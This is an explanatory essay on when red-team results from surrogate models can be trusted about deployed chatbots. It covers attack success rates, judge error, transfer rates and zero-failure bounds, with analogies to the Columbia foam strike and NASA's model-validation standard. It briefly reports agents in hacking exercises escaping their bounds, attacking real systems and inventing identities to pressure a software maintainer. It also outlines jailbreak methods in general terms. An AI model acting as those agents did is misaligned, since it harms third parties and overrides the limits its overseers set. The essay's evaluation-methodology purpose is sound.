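# When red-team findings from surrogate models can be trusted about the deployed target

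## What a surrogate can and cannot show about the real system

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI red team as a group of evaluators who search for a model's vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. Much of their effort goes into jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse.

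The deployed target is the whole system that people use. For a commercial chatbot, this includes a model, filters on its inputs and outputs, a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), sampling settings, and often some tools. Red teams often attack a cheaper or safer surrogate target instead, such as an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), an earlier version of the product, or a simulated copy of its surroundings. People usually use the results to draw conclusions about the deployed target. Those conclusions are sometimes sound, depending on the kind of finding and on how the two systems respond to the same attacks, which someone has to measure.

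### Why evaluators use stand-ins

Researchers attack surrogates partly to save money and time, because automated attacks need many queries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examined one method that makes up to 10,000 tries per harmful request. Other attacks need the model's gradients, which a closed model's customers cannot obtain. The paper used only open-weight models, also because vendors update or retire closed models without notice, which prevents anyone from repeating the experiment later, and because submitting harmful queries frequently led to account suspensions.

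Another danger is that a test can affect live systems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks. The agents had access to the open internet, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm and is now building tighter network controls into its simulations.

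A sealed simulation would have prevented all of that, but it would have been less realistic. The models in those runs were already surrogates in one respect, since the public cannot use them with the filters off. AISI acknowledged this and said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was in other conditions. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes its job as emulating real attacks on end-to-end systems, which involves much more than testing a bare model. Even a complete copy of the product lacks its users, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that they often behave differently from how developers assumed they would.

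Evaluators also use surrogates for the attacker. In the PAIR method, a language model, in place of a person, repeatedly rewrites a harmful request based on the target's replies. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran PAIR with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as the attacker and gave it at most nine replies per request. By contrast, a team that develops a jailbreak on the open model Llama 2 to learn about a closed chatbot is using a surrogate for the target. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this a transfer attack, as opposed to a direct attack, which the attacker develops on the system under test.

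It helps to distinguish surrogate targets from surrogate attackers because they cause different errors. A surrogate target may have different weaknesses from the real one. A surrogate attacker may be too weak to find weaknesses that exist, in which case a clean result is misleading even if the team attacked the real product.

### Four kinds of finding

A red team can report that a failure exists, that it occurs at some rate, that one system is safer than another, or that nobody found a failure. These findings require very different amounts of trust in the surrogate.

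A surrogate can help show that a failure exists in the deployed target even if it hardly resembles the target. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teams often seek only an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour, without trying to count how often it occurs. If the example comes from a surrogate, the team can replay the attack on the target. If the attack works there, that result is the evidence, and the resemblance between the two systems no longer matters.

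The replay may need several attempts, because most models choose their words partly at random and the same input can fail now and work later. An attack that works one time in ten will fail ten replays in a row about 35% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes between counting a request as broken if any attempt succeeds and counting it only if all of them do. One confirmed success shows that the failure exists, but claiming that the attack works reliably requires meeting the stricter standard.

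Claims about rates depend much more on the surrogate, since replaying one attack on the target cannot confirm them. The surrogate has to fail about as often as the target does under the same attacks. When comparing two systems, surrogate tests can misstate both failure rates and still rank the systems correctly, but only if the error is alike for both.

If a red team finds no failures in a surrogate, it has no successful attacks to replay on the deployed target. The team could send all its failed attacks to the target, but that would be a new test of the target, and the attacks nobody thought of would remain untried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. It says that what a red team finds depends on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run, and whether the model has tools. In simulations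 reported in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), rewording the instructions changed the attacks that automated red teamers generated and the harms that surfaced, both in number and in kind. A null result therefore reflects how the team searched at least as much as it reflects the system.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how red-team results change the odds that a model can produce a given harmful output in response to some prompt. If the procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies those odds by 1/ε, or 100 at a 1% false-alarm rate. But if the failure is rare, a null result barely changes the odds.

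### What an attack success rate counts

Most quantitative red teaming reports an attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the published figure is really a share of attack *goals*, a goal being one harmful request, such as a request for help with a phishing site. In its common form:

attack success rate = (goals for which the judge accepts at least one of up to K responses) ÷ (all goals tried)

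The judge is the person or, usually now, the program that decides whether a response counts as a success. The evaluator chooses K, the list of goals and the judge, and changing any of them can change the figure a lot even when the system under test stays the same.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, 90 attempts give about 60%, and 392 attempts give 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized a published comparison that reported 89% success for its own method on Llama 2 and 31% for an older rival. The new method got 392 responses per goal, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, while the rival got one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year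 survival under another. They also sent undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model fifty times each, at a setting that makes its output very random, and reached 83%. Another study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks on that model, though with a somewhat different judge.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same sensitivity. On the open model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than one that wraps it in nested fiction. After they changed the number and arrangement of attempts, its success rate was 50 points lower. Llama 2 refused all fifty of their plain requests when they sent each one once, but when they sent each one a hundred times, half the requests got at least one response that a language model judge rated a success.

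Two systems can have the same failure rate on a single attempt but different rates over many attempts. Suppose one system always fails on 20% of goals and never on the rest, while the other has an independent 20% chance of failing on each attempt at any goal. Single-attempt testing gives a failure rate of 20% for both. With ten attempts per goal, the first system still fails on 20% of goals, but the second fails at least once on about 89%. A surrogate that matches the target at K = 1 may therefore have a very different failure rate from the target at the K a persistent attacker would use.

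The goals can also be at fault. When a list includes requests that aren't clearly harmful, a high success rate on it mostly reflects the choice of requests. One widely used set holds 160 supposedly harmful requests in 16 categories, and unmodified requests from it were counted as successes 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which violates nobody's policy on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly harmless.

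Judge error is the subtlest of these problems, and for surrogates probably the most treacherous. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR be the chance that the judge accepts a real success, and FPR the chance that it accepts a failure. The rate that the evaluator should expect to report is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. (These rates result if the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.) If one system is the surrogate and the other is the deployed target, the evaluator sees a 14-point gap between equally vulnerable systems, and checking the judge's overall accuracy on each would not expose the problem.

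Real judges err by more than that. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack scored 96.0% with a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model following a detailed scoring guide. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

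Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four judges against 596 responses that people had labelled. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97% of the harmful responses, and about one in six of its alarms was false. Three small chat models acting as judges raised few false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the real harm. The purpose-built classifier was right 90% of the time overall. Schwinn and colleagues tested a classifier from the same source on their own data, and for some models and attacks its accuracy was between 45% and 58%, about as good as a coin. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the second data set contains only responses that another judge had already flagged, so the easy refusals are gone. But flagged responses are the ones an attack success rate consists of. Of the 6,642 that Schwinn and colleagues had people label, 1,437 were harmful,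 about 22%. (They did not label unflagged responses, so the harm that judges miss stays unmeasured there.)

The more responses an attack samples, the more likely the judge is to count a harmless one as a success. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, a hundred harmless responses to one request will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the highest reported success rate relied on mass sampling, and its rate became the lowest once they corrected for false successes.

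Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, which rules out comparing an attack allowed one attempt with an attack allowed 392. Measurement validity requires that each rate measure the quantity it is meant to, and bad goals or inconsistent judges prevent that. Both conditions apply in full when one rate comes from a surrogate and the other from the deployed target.

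### The attacks that fail on the surrogate

Suppose the goals, attempts and judge are all sound, and a red team runs the same 1,000 attacks on a surrogate and on the deployed target. Of these, 200 succeed on the surrogate, 60 on the target, and 50 on both.

| | Succeeds on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on surrogate | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Fails on surrogate | 10 | 790 | 800 |
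| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The transfer rate is the share of surrogate successes that also succeed on the target, here 50 of 200, or 25%. The false-pass rate is the share of surrogate failures that succeed on the target, 10 of 800, or 1.25%. The miss rate is the share of target successes that failed on the surrogate, 10 of 60, or 17%.

Now let 150 attacks succeed on the target, still with 50 on both.

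| | Succeeds on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on surrogate | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Fails on surrogate | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The transfer rate is still 25%, but the false-pass rate is now 12.5%, and the surrogate missed 67% of the attacks that work. The transfer rate alone therefore does not measure missed failures.

An attack's failure on the surrogate is weaker evidence in the second table than in the first. It cuts the odds that the attack works on the target by a factor of five in the first table but only about 1.2 in the second, which is hardly enough to justify the compute. Kaur points out that the evidential value of a failed attack generally depends on how sharply the test separates vulnerable systems from sound ones, which cannot be determined from a success rate alone.

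Red teams often search for attacks on an open model, discard those that fail there, and try the rest on the closed one. This fills in only the top row of the table, and the top rows of the two tables are identical, so they cannot learn which situation they are in by searching further in this way.

The remedy is cheap by comparison: pick some surrogate failures at random and run them on the target anyway. A random hundred of the 800 would yield about one success in the first case and about twelve in the second. (Such runs can also serve to correct the surrogate's estimates.)

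The false-pass rate can be small even when the miss rate is very high, because failures usually far outnumber successes in an automated search. If 100,000 attacks fail on the surrogate and 1% of them would work on the target, the team has missed 1,000 working attacks, compared with the 50 it found.

Testing attacks on more surrogates helps somewhat. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) acknowledges that nobody can test every possible surrogate and recommends using at least three, including at least one whose internal representations closely resemble the target's and at least one whose do not. Dissimilar surrogates should reveal attacks that a near-copy would miss. Some attacks that work on the target will still fail on every surrogate tested.

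### Zero successes in n trials

A red-team test in which every attack fails still puts an upper bound on the attack success rate. After zero successes in n independent random trials, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero.

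Kaur applies it to AI. AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, has 520 entries, and a model that gives no harmful answer to any of them has an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, on its failure rate. This is fairly good evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. A clean run of 520 shifts the odds toward a true rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about fourteen, but toward 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A model that fails once in a thousand requests would have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

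That rule holds only for independent, random trials. Benchmark authors write many prompts from few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will tend to refuse the others from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, Kaur's approximate correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 2%. When a human expert chooses each probe after reading the last reply, a sequence of a hundred probes counts as one trial.

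The bound also applies only to the population of attacks that the team sampled. A run with no failures on one kind of input doesn't limit the failure rate on another kind unless something links the two. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because those queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

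In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real third-party systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. The company's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. The situations the company had never tested included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

Medicine also has a useful check for claims of zero adverse events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. The equivalent in red teaming is what Kaur calls a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the failure and measuring how often the failure appears. If it never appears, a clean result on another model is uninformative, and anyone reassured by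 that result has false assurance, a belief that the target is safe based on a test that could not have shown the failure.

The 3/n bound from a clean surrogate run applies only to the surrogate. When no attack succeeds on the surrogate, every attack falls in the bottom row of the table, so the target's success rate on those attacks is the false-pass rate. At the second example's false-pass rate of 12.5%, one in eight of them would work on the deployed target, whether the run had 500 attacks or 50,000.

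## The Columbia foam strike: a damage model used outside its tested range

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a block of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors spent the next week estimating the damage and reported no danger to the flight. During re-entry on 1 February, superheated air entered the wing through a breach the foam had made in its front edge and melted the structure inside. Columbia broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

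Shuttle managers declined to request military pictures of the damaged area, so the engineers never saw it and relied on Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater was a surrogate for the wing, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) documents how people came to trust the formula too much.

### What Crater predicted

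Crater began in 1966 as an equation for micrometeoroid damage to Apollo spacecraft. Between 1979 and 1985 engineers adapted it to the tiles on the shuttle's underside. The penetration depth p is

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S_T^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

Here L, d and ρ_P are the projectile's length, diameter and density. V is its speed at right angles to the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. Engineers chose the constant 0.0195 to fit experiments.

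The experimenters fired small projectiles at single tiles. The largest projectile was 3 cubic inches, because nobody believed anything bigger could hit the orbiter. During the flight, the analysts thought Columbia's foam might measure 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the size of the largest test piece. The Board later estimated the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, or about 400 times the size of that piece.

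| Quantity | Range in which Crater applies | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length ÷ diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density (lb per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

Three of the four quantities are well within range, but the fourth, diameter, strongly affects the predicted depth. For a test cylinder 3/8 inch across and 3 inches long, the size terms in the formula, (L/d)^0.45 × d, come to 0.96. For a cylinder 6 inches across and 20 inches long, they come to 10.3. All else equal, Crater predicts a hole about eleven times as deep for the larger cylinder, and no experiment had tested whether depth keeps growing at that rate.

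For Columbia, Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. If this was right, the foam had exposed the aluminium airframe and the wing might burn through on re-entry. The engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated the depth of the holes in the tests with small projectiles. The formula also did not account for the tile's denser lower layer, which is much stronger than its fragile surface.

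### How the warning got lost

Both reasons were true, and each would have been a fair argument about a small piece of ice. Engineers called Crater "conservative" because it had predicted more damage than occurred in tests. But a model's tendency to overestimate can be relied on only within the range tested, and nobody knew whether Crater would overestimate or underestimate the damage from an object 400 times larger. Calling Crater conservative also made its warnings easier to dismiss, since engineers who expect a model to overestimate damage can explain away almost any alarming result.

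The wing's front edge is made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), a hard and brittle composite, rather than tile. For RCC, the engineers used a different formula that resembled Crater. Its test data came from 1984, when engineers fired cylinders of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long at RCC to help designers choose a panel thickness. For Columbia, this formula indicated penetration at any impact angle above 15 degrees. Of the 15 strike scenarios the team considered, one had the foam hitting the RCC, at 21 degrees.

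The second formula's result was therefore also a warning. The engineers judged, without further calculation, that a strike at 21 degrees would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. Some of them were uncomfortable with this judgment. Density was also a poor guide to the force of the impact. The foam weighed about 1.67 pounds by the Board's estimate, more than twenty times as much as an ice cylinder of the tested size, which weighs about 0.075 pounds.

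The team then concentrated on the tiles. At a Board briefing transcribed by SpaceRef, Board member Sally Ride said there had been "very little discussion of RCC". The conclusion was mostly about tiles, but it was treated as covering the whole wing.

Boeing and NASA did not approve more general impact-simulation codes for this use because matching them to test data would take too long. Nobody checked the damage model's prediction against the wing itself during the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures of the wing and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. To justify the pictures, the engineers had to prove that the damage might be serious, which they could not do without the pictures. The Board thought this reversed the proper burden of proof, which in a dangerous operation is to show that it is safe.

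On 24 January the engineers briefed the manager of the Mission Evaluation Room. They stressed how uncertain they were, but one of their slides was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The last line of that slide gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information, suggested to the Board that a better title would have been "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

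An hour later that manager summarized the analysis to the senior mission managers. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and mentioned uncertainty about the debris's size, impact location and impact angle. He did not mention that the debris was far outside Crater's tested range. The minutes of that meeting omitted the foam strike.

### Firing foam at a real wing panel

After the accident, the Board had foam fired at parts of a wing at the Southwest Research Institute, using a nitrogen gun the institute had used to study bird strikes. Spare RCC panels were scarce and too brittle to take more than one shot each, so the testers practised on fibreglass panels from Enterprise, a shuttle that never went into orbit.

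They then fired foam at panel 6, which had been taken from the shuttle Discovery. The foam made a 5.5-inch crack, showing that it could damage RCC. The Board judged that this crack alone would probably not have let in enough hot air to do serious harm. However, the adjacent panels were still fibreglass, which may have reduced the damage.

Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) implies that the decisive shot took place on 7 July. The target was panel 8 from Atlantis, which had flown 26 missions, and its neighbours were now real RCC as well. The foam weighed 1.67 pounds, hit at 777 feet per second and an angle of 25.1 degrees, and made a hole about 16 by 17 inches. The testers had also turned the foam so that a full edge struck the panel, so the neighbouring panels alone cannot explain the difference between the two shots. Still, if the testing had ended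 with panel 6, many people would have concluded that foam could crack the wing's edge but not breach it.

This test was also a surrogate, because the foam was at room temperature and the panel was not under the vibration and air pressure of flight. Smaller tests had shown that room conditions reproduced the force of the impact well enough. The investigators had worried that the missing vibration and pressure would add to the stress on the wing, but the panel broke even without them. If it had survived, the result would have been much weaker evidence, because the added stress might still have broken the panel in flight.

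The tests also suggest that the warning about the tiles, which the engineers discounted, may well have been false. Foam did insignificant damage to a tile-covered landing-gear door at impact angles under 20 degrees, probably in large part because little of its speed was directed into the surface. At 777 feet per second and 5 degrees, roughly the angle at which foam would have hit that door, the speed at right angles to the surface is about 68 feet per second, compared with about 330 at 25.1 degrees. The fatal damage was to a part of the wing that Crater did not cover.

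### Verification, validation and the validation domain

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means determining whether a model complies with its specifications, that is, whether the calculation is done correctly. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. The Board did not fault the arithmetic in the Crater analysis, but even a fully verified calculation can give the wrong answer about a wing.

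The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* describes validation as assessing whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the prediction. The words "for its intended uses" matter because the intended use sets that tolerance. Crater was usually used before launch to judge whether small pieces of ice would threaten the tiles, and it had a reasonable record at that. Calling it "a validated model" without naming that use made it sound more widely applicable than it was.

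A model's validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared the model with reality and found acceptable agreement. It can differ for each of the model's outputs. A prediction outside the domain may still be right, but the earlier agreement is not direct evidence for it. In red teaming, a surrogate target's validation domain consists of the kinds of attack, numbers of attempts, tools and settings for which someone has run the same tests on the deployed target.

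NASA had also approved the shuttle's bolt catchers without testing the design it flew. Bolt catchers trap the pieces of the large bolts that hold the booster rockets to the fuel tank when explosive charges break them. NASA had tested an early design 24 years before the accident, then approved a changed design by "analysis and similarity". When the Board had catchers of the current design tested, every one failed below the expected load range. One failed at 44,000 pounds, although a bolt could produce a load of 46,000. The Board concluded that the catchers probably played no part in the accident, but nobody had known how weak they were.

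### Measuring the mismatch

"Acceptable agreement" needs a number. When a model predicts a range of outcomes and experiments also give a range, comparing the averages can hide a lot. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg (2008) addressed this problem of summarizing how far predictions differ from data. Their area metric draws two curves, each showing the share of values at or below every possible level, and measures the area between them:

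area = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

F is the curve for the predictions and S is the curve for the observations. Suppose a model predicts four equally likely penetration depths of 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres, and four tests give 2, 5, 8 and 13 millimetres. Both averages are 7 millimetres, so comparing them shows no error.

| Depth (mm) | Predictions at or below | Observations at or below | Gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|
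| 2 to 4 | 0% | 25% | 0.25 × 2 = 0.50 |
| 4 to 5 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 to 6 | 25% | 50% | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 |
| 6 to 8 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 10 to 13 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 |

The total is 1.5 millimetres. The result has the same units as the quantity, so an engineer can compare it directly with the job's tolerance. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

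The area does not show the direction of the error. In this example, the model overstates the depth of the shallow holes and understates that of the deepest one, which is the dangerous one. With only four tests, some of the area is also due to chance. The area measures the mismatch only under tested conditions, so engineers must assume how the error changes to predict elsewhere. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) includes uncertainty about the model's mathematical form in a prediction's total uncertainty, alongside random variation and numerical error. Another approach estimates the discrepancy from a few expensive runs.

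The area metric has a more serious limitation for red teaming. It compares only totals, but a red team also needs to know whether the *same* attacks work on both systems. If every attack either succeeds (1) or fails (0), the area is the difference between the two success rates. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, 200 succeeded on the surrogate and 60 on the target, so the area is 0.14. When 150 succeeded on the target, the area drops to 0.05, which would make the surrogate much better by this metric, even though its miss rate rises from 17% to 67%.

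### The standard that followed

In January 2004 a NASA team drawing lessons from the accident called for an agency-wide standard for models and simulations. NASA issued it as NASA-STD-7009 in July 2008, and the latest revision, from March 2024, has 43 requirements. Projects must follow it only if their own directives invoke it, although NASA highly recommends it for models that support critical decisions.

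Under the standard, a report to decision makers must include the best estimate and either its uncertainty, in numbers or in words, or a plain statement that the uncertainty has not been estimated. It must also include the findings of technical reviews, the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model, and warnings about any broken assumptions or exceeded limits.

Under the requirement closest to the Columbia case, engineers may use a model outside its validation domain, but they must attach a warning to the results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. For Crater, the warning could have said that the foam's diameter was 6 inches against a limit of 2, that its volume was 400 times the largest tested, and that the effect on accuracy was unknown. The last line of the engineers' slide gave much of this information, but the slide's title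 suggested the opposite.

Such a warning would have been harder to leave out of a short oral summary, though it might not have saved Columbia. Before any analysis began, managers had told colleagues that the strike was not a safety issue, and the engineers did raise the problem of size at their briefing.

The standard also has a credibility scale, which rates the evidence behind a result from 0 to 4 on several factors. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Babula, Bertch and colleagues, describes the original 2008 version, which had eight factors: verification, validation, quality of the input data, uncertainty, sensitivity to changes in the inputs, history of use, management, and people's qualifications. The overall score was the lowest of the eight. Earlier drafts had used a weighted average, but a NASA board changed this in the final review, reasoning that a chain is only as strong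 as its weakest link. A result with seven scores of 4 and one of 1 has a simple average of 3.6 but an overall score of 1.

The 2024 version has eleven factors, five for the model's development and six for the particular result. NASA now advises against combining them at all, because they are largely independent. For validation the levels are roughly these:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Results match the real system in its operating environment, across its full range of operation |
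| 3 | Results match the real system in a representative environment, across much of that range |
| 2 | Results match a similar system, at points within the real system's range |
| 1 | The model is sound in concept and suits the problem |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

At levels 2 to 4, a more accurate model that has itself reached that level can replace the measurements. Crater would have reached level 1 at best for a strike as large as Columbia's, since no test came near that size. A red-team simulation checked only against a similar chatbot could reach level 2 at most.

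NASA sets no minimum score. The scale rates the rigour of the work, and decision makers judge whether that rigour is enough for their decision. A manager can still accept a poor score, but at least has to see it. NASA (2026) approved a revised handbook to the standard, which includes guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Foam hits wherever the airflow takes it, regardless of which parts of the wing anyone has tested. But an attacker who finds that a chatbot resists the usual attacks will try unusual ones, and so tends to end up outside the validation domain. An average measure of mismatch, such as the area metric, is therefore better suited to random hazards than to attackers, who keep looking for the rare attack that works.

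The limits of an AI surrogate's validation domain are also much harder to state. A few numbers describe a foam strike fairly well, although the Board found that the damage could vary greatly with location and orientation. Nobody has a comparable list of quantities that determine whether a jailbreak will work, and rewording a request can turn a refusal into an answer. A red team can report which languages, attack methods and numbers of attempts it compared on both systems, but it cannot draw a boundary as clear as "diameter up to 2 inches". The vendor's next update may also change the deployed target, much faster than aging changes a wing panel.

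The confirming test is far easier to run in AI, however. A red team with the vendor's permission can replay an attack on the deployed target hundreds of times in an afternoon, whereas the Board needed months of preparation and a scarce panel that could take only one shot.

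## Correcting a cheap simulation with a few expensive runs

Engineers often have an accurate computer model that they can run only a few times and a rough one that they can run thousands of times. They can run both on some of the same cases, measure how the results differ, and use the difference to correct the rough model's results on the other cases. A red team can do the same with thousands of attacks on a surrogate and a few hundred replays on the deployed target. The benefit depends on how closely the surrogate's results on individual attacks match the target's.

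### A scale factor and a discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, proposed a method that engineers still use. Their example combined two versions of an oil reservoir simulator, one of them slower and more detailed than the other. For two such models the method assumes that

high(x) = r × low(x) + d(x)

Here x stands for the inputs, such as the properties of the rock, and low(x) and high(x) are the outputs of the low-fidelity and high-fidelity models. The scale factor r converts changes in low(x) into changes in high(x). If r is 1.2, two cases that differ by 10 units in the low-fidelity model should differ by about 12 in the high-fidelity one. The discrepancy d(x) is the difference that remains after scaling, and its size can vary with the input.

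Kennedy and O'Hagan treated d as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The unknown value of d at any input has a normal distribution, and the values at two inputs are more strongly correlated the closer the inputs are.

*Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes* (Le Gratiet, 2011) explains how to use the expensive runs to correct the cheap model. Engineers run the cheap model at many inputs and the expensive model at a few of the same ones, then use the shared inputs to fit a line that predicts the expensive output from the cheap one. The slope estimates r, the intercept estimates the average of d, and the leftover errors show how d varies. The method assumes that once engineers know the cheap output at x, cheap outputs at other inputs add no information about high(x).

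Suppose r is 1.2 and, at one input, the fast model gives a pressure of 100 and the slow one gives 126. Then d at that input is 126 − 1.2 × 100 = 6. Suppose also that d averages zero across all inputs, with a standard deviation of 5. At a new input, where d has correlation k with its value at the first input, the best guess for d is 6k, with a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − k²).

| Distance from the expensive run | k | Best guess for d | Standard deviation |
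|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Short | 0.9 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Long | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

To predict the expensive output at the new input, engineers multiply the cheap output by 1.2 and add their best guess for d. The prediction is almost certain near the expensive run. Far from it, the run doesn't help estimate d, so the prediction is just the scaled cheap output, with the full spread of 5.

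O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, shows the same pattern for a single model with one input. The 95% band around the prediction shrinks to zero at each input where the model was run. With five runs, the band is negligible everywhere between those inputs but widens rapidly outside them. When the output varies smoothly, this approach can need far fewer runs. With three, O'Hagan estimated the model's average output about as precisely as ordinary random sampling would with 500.

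The spread of 5 is also estimated from the same few expensive runs. For a case like the foam that struck Columbia, which was hundreds of times larger than any test piece, the method would at best give a very wide range, and even that range might be too narrow.

Researchers have since applied the 2000 model to alloy design, and *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses it for climate-scale simulations.

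### Calibration against real observations

The expensive model is still a model. A year later Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, extended the idea to measurements of the real world, with data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk in Russia as one example. Their equation is

observation = model(x, u) + b(x) + noise

The new term u stands for settings that nobody knows exactly, such as a drag coefficient. Calibration means using observations to learn about them. Modellers had usually chosen the values of u that best fitted the data, then treated them as true. Kennedy and O'Hagan kept the remaining uncertainty about u in the predictions and added b(x), the error that persists even at the best settings.

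A good fit does not show that u is correct, because for any value of u, some function b makes the equation fit reality perfectly. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, illustrates this with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. At low effort it yields 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but at higher effort friction reduces the yield. The model omits friction and sets work equal to u times effort at every level of effort.

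Without a discrepancy term, 91 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4 gave an estimate for u of 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The true value, 0.65, is more than six standard deviations away, and more data only increase confidence in the wrong answer. With a discrepancy term, the estimate was suitably uncertain, though it still missed the true value. Predictions within the range of the data were good and improved with more observations, but predictions at an effort of 6 did not improve, because observations below 4 carry no information about friction at 6.

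*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) supports this division. It notes that the method can give unreasonable values for the settings, and analyzes theoretically why the predictions are more robust. O'Hagan's remedy for the settings is to use outside knowledge about the discrepancy, for example that the loss to friction is zero at zero effort and grows as effort rises.

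Red teams face the same ambiguity. Suppose 20% of attacks succeed on an open model and 6% on a commercial chatbot built from a similar one. Perhaps a filter stops 70% of the attacks that would otherwise work, or perhaps the chatbot has no effective filter and its developer trained it to refuse more often. Both explanations fit the two rates equally well and predict about 6% for another batch of similar attacks. Their predictions differ for an attack that gets past filters, such as one that hides its wording in a code. A team that adjusts its surrogate until the success rates match has therefore learned little about why attacks on the target fail.

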